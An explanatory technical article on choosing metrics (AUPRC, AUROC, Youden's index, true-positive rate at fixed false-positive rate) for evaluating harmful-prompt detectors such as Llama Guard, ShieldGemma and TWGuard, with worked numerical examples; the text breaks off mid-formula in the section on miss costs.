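# Choosing metrics for detecting rare harmful prompts: AUPRC, Youden's index and true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

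## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A guardrail, or harmful-prompt detector, is a classifier that screens the prompts people send to a language model. It gives each prompt a score, with a higher score meaning that the prompt is more likely harmful, and flags every prompt whose score reaches a threshold. The operator can then block the flagged prompt or warn the user. Raising the threshold reduces the number of benign prompts flagged but increases the number of harmful prompts missed. Because harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, a detector that flags only a small fraction of benign prompts can still flag far more benign prompts than harmful ones. The measures used to deal with these problems come mostly from signal detection theory and medical testing, where the score might be the level of a blood marker and the positives are the patients who have the disease.

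### Where the score comes from

Many guardrails are language models. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained Meta's Llama 2 model to begin its verdict on a prompt with the single token "safe" or "unsafe", and took the score from the probability of that first token. The score distinguishes a prompt with a 45% chance of "unsafe" from one with a 0.1% chance, although the written verdict for both is "safe".

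Later guard models refine the arithmetic. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a prompt violates a policy, and the ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, computed its score as

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of a token and T and α are constants that the developer sets. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values behind the team's main results, this is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" has 0.60, the score is 0.33. Raising T to 2 moves it to 0.41, closer to one half. The guard model in *Granite Guardian* (2024) first adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "Yes" and of "No" among the 20 likeliest tokens, and leaves the threshold to whoever deploys it. Where a detector gives a separate score for each category of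 harm, Inan and colleagues take the highest as the overall score.

Some detectors give no usable score. Inan and colleagues could not compute a precision-recall area for GPT-4 or for Microsoft's Azure content filter, because neither returned a probability (Azure's returned a whole number from 0 to 6 per category). A detector that returns only a verdict has one operating point (one pair of error rates), so an operator who finds it too strict has no threshold to adjust. The guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score as part of its answer.

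A probe scores a prompt without needing a written answer. It is a small classifier trained on activations, the vectors of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads the prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took the activations after one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and rescaled each coordinate to a common spread. A logistic regression then gave each coordinate a weight. The score is w·x + b, where x is the rescaled vector, w is the list of weights and b is an offset, and it can be any real number. Probes add little computation because the language model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes built for production use that score an exchange token by token while the model is still answering. The scores are smoothed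 across neighbouring tokens so that an isolated spike does not cause the exchange to be flagged.

### Counting the mistakes

Once the threshold is fixed, every labelled prompt falls into one of four boxes. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later member of the Llama Guard family, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 133 of them harmful. It missed 58 harmful prompts and flagged 14 benign ones. Subtraction fills in the rest of the table, which statisticians call the confusion matrix:

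| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 (true positives) | 58 (false negatives) | 133 |
| Benign | 14 (false positives) | 518 (true negatives) | 532 |
| Total | 89 | 576 | 665 |

All the basic rates are ratios of these counts:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags: 75/133, or 56.4%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags: 14/532, or 2.6%.
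- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 75/89, or 84.3%.
- Prevalence is the share of harmful prompts in the whole set: 133/665, or 20%.

TPR and FPR each use one row of the table, containing either harmful or benign prompts. Precision uses a column, which contains both, so it can change with the proportion of harmful prompts even when TPR and FPR stay the same.

An FPR also depends on the benign prompts used to measure it. Tsatsos ran his probes on 1,319 hard negatives, which are benign prompts that sound harmful, from the public benchmark OR-Bench. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of them, depending on the language model. The same detector at the same threshold has a much higher FPR on hard negatives than on requests for recipes.

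### Why rarity changes the picture

Suppose a detector with known TPR and FPR screens N prompts, of which a share π is harmful. There are πN harmful prompts, and the detector flags πN·TPR of them. There are (1 − π)N benign prompts, and it flags (1 − π)N·FPR of those. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

With the Taiwanese figures, 0.2 × 0.564 / (0.2 × 0.564 + 0.8 × 0.026) comes to 84%, as before. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged prompt is harmful equal the odds that any prompt is harmful, π/(1 − π), multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is about 21 for Llama-Guard-3-8B. At a prevalence of 20%, this raises the odds from 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1. At 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to only 21 to 99, so a flagged prompt is still more likely to be benign than harmful.

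Chu and colleagues set the 20% share of harmful prompts by design. Their full collection is 7.18% harmful, which they describe as the natural distribution in real conversations, but that is probably too high for a chatbot. Of the 1,302 harmful prompts, 633 are variants that a language model wrote and annotators approved, and another 621 come from a bulletin board. In the chat logs they started from, automatic screening followed by human annotation found 48 harmful prompts among 21,012 distinct ones, or about 0.23%. This is a lower bound because screening may have missed some.

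The next table applies the TPR and FPR of Llama-Guard-3-8B to each of these prevalences and to 1%, assuming that both rates stay the same as prevalence changes. The last two columns give accuracy, the share of all prompts that a detector classifies correctly, for the guard model and for a dummy detector that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
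|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 89.2% | 80.0% |
| 7.18% | 62% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.23% | 4.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Down the table, precision falls sharply while accuracy rises. In the bottom row, only about one flag in 21 is correct, yet accuracy is above 97%, and the dummy's accuracy is higher still. Accuracy is π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR), and the dummy scores 1 − π, so the detector's lead is π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR. That lead is positive only when true catches outnumber false alarms, which means precision is above one half. When harm is rare, few detectors reach that precision at a useful threshold, so an operator who judged them by accuracy would switch most of them off. Accuracy treats a missed harmful prompt and a needless flag as equally bad, and when π is small it depends almost entirely on the benign prompts.

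Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the example of a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 applied to 20 items. If 10 items are positive, accuracy and precision are both 0.6. If only 5 are positive, accuracy is still 0.6 but precision falls to 0.33.

### Curves over all thresholds

The rates described so far are all measured at one threshold. Evaluators often use 0.5 by convention. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, reports the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at that threshold. To see how a detector performs at other thresholds, evaluators vary the threshold from high to low and plot how the rates change.

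The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing and the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the curve moves up a step for each harmful prompt flagged and right a step for each benign one, until the detector flags everything and the curve reaches (1, 1). A detector that scores at random follows the diagonal, and a perfect one goes straight up the left side and then along the top. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged, a property listed in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. Raising T in the ShieldGemma formula, with α at zero, therefore doesn't change the ROC curve, though it changes which prompts a threshold such as 0.4 lets through. Prevalence doesn't affect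 the curve either, because each axis is a rate within one class.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It is also the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one, with ties counting half. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* (Colak, Mutlu and colleagues, 2012) computes it pair by pair in this way. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the first harmful prompt outscores all three benign ones. The second outscores one, ties with one and scores below one. The total is 4.5 out of 6 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

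The precision-recall curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall. Precision can move either way, but it usually starts high and falls, and it ends at the prevalence, because that is the precision of a detector that flags everything. A random detector gives a flat line at the same height, which Saito and Rehmsmeier put at 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.09 for one with ten negatives to each positive. At a given prevalence, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on prevalence and AUROC does not.

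### Detectors A and B

Two invented detectors show how much a single area under a curve can leave out. Both give benign prompts scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful prompts have a mean score of 2 with both detectors, but the standard deviation of those scores is 1 for detector A and 2 for detector B. B could be a detector that gives blatant requests very high scores but can barely distinguish disguised ones from benign prompts.

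AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. The harmful score minus the benign score is normally distributed with mean 2, and its variance is the sum of the two score variances, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for A and 4 + 1 = 5 for B. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 for A and Φ(2/√5) = 0.814 for B, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so A has a clearly higher AUROC.

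The whole ROC curve has a formula too. In the binormal model, which Colak and colleagues use as their parametric method, TPR = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR)). Here a is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the harmful scores, and b is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. Detector A has a = 2 and b = 1; detector B has a = 1 and b = 0.5. A few thresholds, with precision worked out at a prevalence of 1%, give the shape of both kinds of curve:

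| Threshold | FPR, both | TPR of A | TPR of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 54.3% | 69.8% |

The curves cross at threshold 2, where each detector catches half of the harmful prompts. A catches more below that threshold, and B catches more above it. At threshold 3, B catches nearly twice as many as A with the same small number of false alarms. A's lead in area under the ROC curve comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept, where most of that area lies.

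At thresholds below −2, B's ROC curve dips under the diagonal because its scores for harmful prompts are spread so widely that some fall below almost all benign scores. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* calls such curves improper and cites evidence that real detectors do not have these "hooks". B's hook begins only after the detector has flagged 97.7% of benign prompts, so it does not affect any practical choice.

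Real detectors can also have different AUROCs but catch similar shares of harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares several detectors, setting the false-positive rate for each language model to the rate at which that model itself refuses harmless prompts. A word-count classifier with an AUROC of 0.75 caught 23.9% of harmful prompts, while Latent Guard, with an AUROC of only 0.65, caught 24.1%.

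Whether A or B is the better detector depends on what the operator needs to know. AUPRC measures how well a detector ranks prompts at a given prevalence of harmful prompts, such as one in a hundred. Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, provides one rule for choosing the threshold that best balances the two error rates. If the operator can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, the TPR at a fixed FPR measures how much of the harm the detector catches within that limit.

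## Comparing detectors with AUPRC

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. It is high when the detector ranks harmful prompts at the top with few benign prompts among them. It needs no threshold, so researchers use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. AUPRC depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, and changing that share can change which of two detectors has the higher AUPRC.

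### Average precision on ten prompts

One common way to compute AUPRC is average precision. Sort the prompts by score and lower the threshold past one score at a time. If the n-th threshold gives recall Rₙ and precision Pₙ, then

average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes this sum. Each precision counts in proportion to the recall gained at that threshold, so a threshold that lets in only benign prompts adds nothing. Suppose a detector ranks ten prompts, three of them harmful, as follows:

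| Rank | Label | Recall | Precision | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | Benign | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | Harmful | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
| 4 | Benign | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 5 | Benign | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 6 | Harmful | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0.167 |
| 7–10 | Benign | 3/3 | falls to 3/10 | 0 |

When all scores differ, as they do here, each harmful prompt raises recall by the same amount, so average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the harmful prompts. This gives (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 = 0.722.

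The benign prompts at the bottom of the list don't affect the sum. If the test set had a hundred more benign prompts, all scoring lower than these ten, average precision would still be 0.722. AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.99, because each of the three harmful prompts would outscore a hundred more benign ones. Flach and Kull refer to this property in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* when they describe precision-recall analysis as suited to tasks where true negatives add no value.

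### Joining the points

Average precision treats the precision-recall curve as a series of steps. Some packages use the trapezoidal rule instead, which draws a straight line between neighbouring points and measures the area underneath. The straight line is valid on a ROC curve because an operator can flip a coin for each prompt to choose between two thresholds, and the resulting TPR and FPR will both be halfway between their values at those thresholds. Precision will not be halfway, because its denominator, the number of flagged prompts, also changes between the thresholds.

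Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, work through a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold a classifier has 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and at the next it has 10 and 30. Each extra true positive therefore costs 5 false ones. After x extra true positives, precision is

(5 + x) / (5 + x + 5 + 5x)

With one extra true positive, recall is 0.30 and precision is 6/16, or 0.375, whereas the straight line gives a precision of 0.45. The error grows with the distance between the points. In their extreme example, a classifier reaches perfect precision at a recall of 0.02, and the next point on its curve is where it flags everything. The correct area under the curve is 0.031, but a straight line gives 0.50.

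Points on the precision-recall curve lie far apart when many prompts share a score. For example, a filter that sorts prompts into four severity levels gives at most four points. If the detector in the table gave its top prompt 0.9 and the other nine 0.1, it would have only two points, one at recall 1/3 with precision 1 and one at recall 1 with precision 0.3. Average precision applies the lower precision to all the recall gained in the tied block and comes to 0.53. Davis and Goadrich's interpolation gives 0.61, and a straight line between the points gives 0.77. The straight-line result is higher than the 0.72 that average precision gave the full ranking, even though the detector no longer ranks nine of its ten prompts relative to each other.

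Joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines does not always overstate AUPRC. On the original list, which has no ties, it gives 0.68. This is lower than the average precision, which uses the precision right after each harmful prompt raises it. Serious overstatement comes from ties and other wide gaps between points.

Software packages calculate AUPRC in different ways. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten tools, which they estimate more than 3,000 published studies have used. One test used a classifier that labelled a single cluster of blood cells as a particular type of T cell and all other cells as something else, so it had only one operating point. The ten tools gave six different AUPRC values for it, from 0.416 to 0.684. Generally, tools that used average precision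 gave values at the low end, and tools that joined points on the curve with a straight line gave values at the high end.

The choice of tool also changed rankings. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first with some tools and last with others. Chen and colleagues traced further differences to tools that always start the curve at a precision of 1, or that order tied items by their position in the input file. Most of the tools gave exactly the same AUROC.

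Tools that report AUPRC may calculate it differently. Lightning AI's *Average Precision* documentation calls average precision equivalent to AUPRC, whereas scikit-learn's documentation warns that average precision differs from the trapezoidal area, which "can be too optimistic". Chen and colleagues ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method. Comparing two guardrails requires at least running both sets of scores through the same function, and the result still needs caution if one guardrail produces many tied scores.

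### What a random ranker scores

An AUPRC of 0.30 may be excellent or worthless, depending on prevalence. A random detector's TPR and FPR are equal at any threshold, so they cancel in the precision formula, and precision equals the prevalence π at every level of recall. Its AUPRC is therefore also π, which is 0.01 when one prompt in a hundred is harmful.

Short lists inflate this baseline. A random ranking of ten prompts, three of them harmful, has an expected average precision of 0.45, compared with a prevalence of 0.30, because a harmful prompt that lands near the top by chance contributes a high precision. For 665 prompts, 133 of them harmful, the difference is negligible, with an expected average precision of 0.207 and a prevalence of 0.20.

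### How the order of A and B reverses

Detectors A and B from the running example differ only in how widely their scores for harmful prompts spread, and A has the higher AUROC at any prevalence (0.92 against 0.81). Their AUPRCs are as follows:

| Prevalence | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B | Random ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
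| 1% | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

Detector A has the higher AUPRC on a balanced test set, the two detectors are level when about 5% of prompts are harmful, and B is well ahead at 1%. Only the mix of prompts differs between these test sets. Each detector's score distributions for harmful and benign prompts stay the same.

The ranking changes with prevalence because the larger gap in precision moves from high recall to low recall. At 20% recall, B flags far fewer benign prompts than A, but on a balanced set this makes little difference because both have a precision of 99% or more. At 80% recall, A flags fewer, and its precision on the balanced set is 87%, compared with 68% for B. At 1% prevalence, A's precision at 20% recall is 47% and B's is 95%. A is still ahead at 80% recall, with 6% against 2%, but precisions this low add almost nothing to the area. More than four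 fifths of A's area and more than nine tenths of B's now come from the first half of the recall axis.

AUPRC measured on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful can rank two guardrails in the wrong order for traffic where harmful prompts are rare. An evaluator can check for this without a new test set.

### Recomputing the area at a chosen prevalence

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, reweight the false positives so that precision takes the value it would have at a reference prevalence π₀. If the test set has prevalence π, then

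precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w·FP), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

where TP and FP are the counts of true and false positives. This is the precision formula with π₀ in place of π, written in counts. They call the procedure calibration, though it has nothing to do with a calibration split, and it leaves the scores and the threshold alone. Doing this at every threshold and then summing as before gives the reweighted area. In practice, an evaluator can pass a weight of w for each benign prompt and 1 for each harmful prompt to scikit-learn's function, which accepts sample weights.

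The ten-prompt list has a prevalence of 30%. Lowering it to 1% requires w = 0.3 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about 42, so each benign prompt counts as 42. The precisions at the three harmful prompts become 1, 0.045 and 0.023, and average precision drops from 0.72 to 0.36.

An older method randomly discards examples until the test set has the desired prevalence, computes the area, and repeats this many times, averaging the results to reduce sampling noise. Siblini and colleagues tested their formula against this method on credit-card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and it gave nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 random draws. They also generated a million scores from two overlapping normal distributions. As they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, the ordinary AUPRC fell steeply, while the reweighted AUPRC, with π₀ fixed at 0.5, stayed almost flat.

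The choice of π₀ affects which model ranks highest, as it does for A and B. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 public datasets. Most of the datasets were roughly balanced, and the measures largely agreed. But the measures often disagreed on the four datasets with a prevalence below 1%, where reweighting to a prevalence of 50% produced rankings closer to those of AUROC than to those of the original AUPRC. For a system about to be deployed, they suggest setting π₀ to the lowest prevalence the developer expects, which gives the worst case.

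Reweighting assumes that scores within each class have the same distribution in the benchmark as in real traffic. It changes the proportion of benign prompts but not their kind. If the benign half of a benchmark consists of hard negatives, reweighting the benchmark to 1% harmful prompts describes traffic in which the other 99% are hard negatives, and the resulting AUPRC is far too low for traffic from ordinary users. If the harmful half consists of blatant requests while real attackers disguise theirs, the AUPRC is too high.

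Large weights also amplify the effect of chance on the area. If the top two prompts in the ten-prompt list are swapped, so that a benign one comes first, the area reweighted to 1% falls from 0.36 to 0.03. A real test set is larger, but when w is 42 its reweighted area can still depend on a few high-scoring benign prompts. An evaluator who cares about rare harm therefore needs many benign prompts, even if the test set already has plenty of harmful ones.

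### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers hold that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They usually argue from the size of the benign class. In a set of a million prompts, 1% of them harmful, lowering A's threshold from 3 to 2 raises its false alarms from about 1,300 to 22,500. On a ROC plot, this moves the operating point by about 2% of the width of the horizontal axis. On a precision-recall plot, precision drops from 54% to 18%. Davis and Goadrich make this point with cancer-detection data, on which two algorithms look comparable in the ROC plot and clearly different in the precision-recall plot.

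They also show that a higher AUROC can come with a much lower AUPRC. In their example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one curve has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of only 0.038. The other has a lower AUROC, 0.813, but an AUPRC of 0.514, because more than half of the positives rank very high.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same conflict among real tools. They tested five programs that search a genome for a class of short genes, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but its AUPRC was about twice as high, 0.106, because more of its top-scoring candidates were true positives. They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, and AUPRC was higher for the one that ranked more positives near the top.

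A theorem by Davis and Goadrich limits when such conflicts can arise. If one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's, and the reverse also holds. At equal recall, the two detectors have the same number of true positives, so the one with the lower FPR has fewer false positives and thus higher precision. The two areas can therefore rank detectors in opposite orders only if the curves cross, as those of A and B do.

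McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that rarity is a reason to prefer AUPRC. They write both areas in the same form. Draw a harmful prompt at random and set the threshold t at its score. Averaging over all such draws,

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

where E denotes the average and the flag rate is the share of all prompts that score above t. The AUPRC expression follows from precision, since (1 − π)·FPR divided by the flag rate is the share of flags that are benign. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the two areas differ only in that division. For A at 1% prevalence, the flag rate is about 50% at threshold 0 and 0.29% at threshold 3. Dividing by it doubles the FPR at threshold 0 and multiplies the FPR at threshold 3 by about 340. In AUPRC, false positives therefore cost most where the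 detector flags little.

McDermott and colleagues then ask how much correcting one ranking mistake raises each area. They define a mistake as a harmful prompt ranked directly below a benign one. The ten-prompt list has two, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair correctly orders one more of the 21 pairings of a harmful prompt with a benign one, so AUROC rises by 0.048. Average precision rises by 0.111 for the swap near the top and by 0.033 for the lower one.

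The theorem that AUPRC always gains more from the higher-scoring correction is too strong. When a harmful prompt moves up one place to rank k, past a benign one, AUPRC rises by the precision at the prompt's old rank divided by k and by the number of harmful prompts. A correction further down can therefore be worth more if precision has risen in between. Suppose a ranking has, from the top, five benign prompts, four harmful, one benign and one harmful. Moving the first harmful prompt up one place raises its precision from 1/6 to 1/5, a gain of 0.033, while moving the last one up raises its precision from 5/11 to 1/2, a gain of 0.045. The theorem's conclusion does hold when precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it usually does for a useful detector.

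They therefore recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in view, and for screening tasks in which a miss is very serious, because the mistakes that matter there are at low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and only the top-scoring cases will get attention, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive experiments. They do not give rarity as a reason for choosing either metric.

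McDermott and colleagues searched the literature and found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 gave no source. The claim was most often misattributed to Davis and Goadrich, who prefer precision-recall curves for skewed data but, as McDermott and colleagues point out, never argue that the area under the curve should replace AUROC.

Detectors A and B support parts of both positions. Suppose flagging blocks the prompt, and the operator of the million-prompt service will accept about 1,300 wrongly blocked prompts. At that limit, B catches 31% of the harmful prompts and A catches 16%, so B is the better choice. AUPRC at 1% ranks the two correctly and AUROC does not, as Davis and Goadrich or Saito and Rehmsmeier would expect.

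Suppose that flagging only sends a prompt to a slower and more careful classifier, and that the operator wants 84% of the harmful prompts to reach it. A then has to send 16% of the benign prompts as well, and B has to send half of them. A is clearly better, but AUPRC at 1% prevalence ranks B higher. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but they differ in how much harm a false alarm does, so McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone does not decide which metric to use.

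Their preference for AUROC as the neutral measure is less convincing for guardrails. Treating all ranking mistakes alike is reasonable when nobody knows how the detector will be used, but a guardrail that blocks prompts nearly always has to run at a low FPR. For that use, AUPRC computed at the prevalence of harmful prompts in real traffic is a better guide than AUROC, provided the evaluator chooses it because of the harm false alarms cause and also looks at the curves.

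Precision-recall-gain curves, Flach and Kull's alternative, do not help much when harm is rare. They replace precision with (precision − π) / ((1 − π)·precision), where π is the prevalence. This gain is 0 for a random ranker and 1 for a perfect one, but Siblini and colleagues note that nearly every value is close to 1 at very low prevalence. At 1% prevalence and threshold 3, A's precision is 54% and B's is 70%, but their gains are 0.991 and 0.996.

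### Groups with different rates of harm

McDermott and colleagues also object to AUPRC on fairness grounds. Suppose the data contain two groups, and positives are much rarer in one. High scores then belong mostly to the group with more positives, and corrections among high scores raise AUPRC most. They prove that, as the prevalence of positives in the lower-prevalence group approaches zero, the correction that most improves AUPRC almost certainly involves only examples from the other group. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the lower-prevalence group.

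In a simulation, they gave two groups prevalences of 5% and 1% and improved a ranking step by step, each time choosing the change that most increased either AUROC or AUPRC. When they chose by AUROC, both groups improved together. When they chose by AUPRC, the 5% group improved more. In a more realistic version, where each step shuffled all the scores slightly and could make some of them worse, choosing by AUPRC lowered AUROC within the 1% group.

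The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments used models trained on four public datasets and tested, for sex and race in each, whether a high overall AUPRC went along with a larger gap between groups than a high overall AUROC did. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation is based on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute.

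For a guardrail, the groups could be languages. If a test set has many harmful English prompts and few harmful Hokkien ones, a developer who selects models by overall AUPRC may keep improving detection mainly in English. Computing AUPRC separately for each language would reveal this, but raw AUPRCs are not comparable between groups with different prevalences. Siblini and colleagues suggest reweighting every group to the same reference prevalence before comparing them.

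### AUPRC in guardrail research

Guardrail developers adopted AUPRC early. OpenAI used it in a 2022 paper on its moderation system, and Inan and colleagues used it for Llama Guard a year later. It appealed to developers because they could compare classifiers without agreeing on a threshold.

Chu and colleagues give the same reason in 2026. They trained Llama-Guard-3-8B further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts to make their guard model, TWGuard, and AUPRC on their 665 test prompts rose from 0.654 to 0.970. Random ranking would score about 0.20 on that test set. They calculated AUPRC with the trapezoidal rule, which should matter little if the scores are mostly distinct but could distort the result if many token probabilities round to the same value. The training and test prompts came from the same pool, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with those sources. On ToxicChat, a separate collection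 of real chatbot prompts, they report only F1, which rose from 0.538 to 0.645.

They also trained two variants on smaller sets, only one of which included harmful prompts written by a language model. About half of the prompts in each set were harmful. The table shows each model's AUPRC and its results at the built-in threshold. The counts are calculated from the published rates. The last column shows what precision would be if 1% of prompts were harmful, which means counting each benign test prompt about 25 times.

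| Model | AUPRC at 20% | Recall | Benign prompts flagged, of 532 | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.654 | 56.4% | 14 | 18% |
| Balanced, no generated prompts | 0.952 | 97.7% | 9 | 37% |
| Balanced, with generated prompts | 0.950 | 96.2% | 5 | 51% |
| TWGuard | 0.970 | 94.0% | 1 | 83% |

The two balanced variants differ in area by only 0.002, which is less than the maximum of 0.0075 that any one of the 133 harmful prompts can contribute to average precision. Yet one variant flags nearly twice as many benign prompts as the other, and users would notice that difference at 1% prevalence. TWGuard's 83% is fragile because it is based on a single false positive, and with three it would be 63%.

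AUPRC alone would not have shown any of these false-alarm counts. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show where to put the threshold. It also averages over operating points that an operator will never use. At a prevalence of 5%, A and B have the same AUPRC of 0.54, but B catches far more harmful prompts with the threshold at 3, and A catches more with it at 1.

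## Choosing a threshold with Youden's index

AUPRC compares rankings, so an operator who has used it to choose a detector still needs a threshold. Youden's index provides a common rule for picking one. At any threshold the index is

J = TPR − FPR

and the rule is to choose the threshold where J is largest. J is 1 for a detector that flags every harmful prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a detector that flags both kinds at the same rate. A negative value means that the detector flags benign prompts more often than harmful ones, so reversing its verdicts would improve it. On the Taiwanese prompts, Llama-Guard-3-8B has a J of 0.54.

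The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula in *Science* in 1884 as a measure of how successful predictions are. William J. Youden proposed it in the journal *Cancer* in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Medical researchers now call it Youden's index, and meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score.

Maximising J is usually a poor way to set the threshold of a guardrail that blocks prompts. It assumes how much worse it is to miss a harmful prompt than to block a harmless one, and that assumption becomes more extreme as harmful prompts become rarer.

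### J on the ROC curve

On a ROC plot, J is the vertical distance from the detector's operating point to the diagonal. As the operator lowers the threshold, J grows as long as flagging one more percentage point of benign prompts also flags more than one more percentage point of harmful prompts. J peaks where the slope of the curve falls to 1. The slope at each score is the density of harmful prompts there divided by the density of benign prompts, so Youden's threshold is a score that is equally common in both classes.

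Detector A's two score distributions have the same width, so they cross halfway between their means, at a score of 1. At that threshold, TPR is 84.1%, FPR is 15.9% and J is 0.683. Detector B's harmful scores spread more widely, and its best threshold is about 1.24, where TPR is 64.8%, FPR is 10.8% and J is 0.541. A has the higher J and the higher AUROC, but B has the higher AUPRC when 1% of prompts are harmful.

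Balanced accuracy is Youden's index J on a different scale. It is the average of TPR, the share of harmful prompts classified correctly, and 1 − FPR, the share of benign prompts classified correctly. It equals (1 + J)/2, which gives 0.84 for A and 0.77 for B. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so Youden's threshold is also the most accurate one. If a detector returns only a yes-or-no verdict, its balanced accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve drawn with straight lines from its one operating point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

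Evaluators use J in two different ways. They can compute it for a classifier whose behaviour is already fixed, to summarise two error rates in one number. They can also search for the threshold that maximises it and run the detector there. A misleading summary can be corrected by looking at the two rates behind it, but a badly chosen threshold decides how many people have their prompts blocked. (If the same prompts serve both to choose the threshold and to measure J, the result also tends to be too high.)

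### How much a miss has to cost

Let C_miss be the cost of missing one harmful prompt and C_fa the cost of one false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. With a share π of prompts harmful, the expected cost per prompt is

cost = π·C_miss·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·C_fa·FPR

Suppose that π·C_miss and (1 − π)·C_fa are both equal to some number k. The cost is then k·(1 − TPR + FPR), or k·(1 − J), and the threshold with the highest J is also the cheapest. If the two products differ, the cheapest threshold on a smooth ROC curve is where the slope equals

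(1 − π)·C_fa / (π·C_miss)

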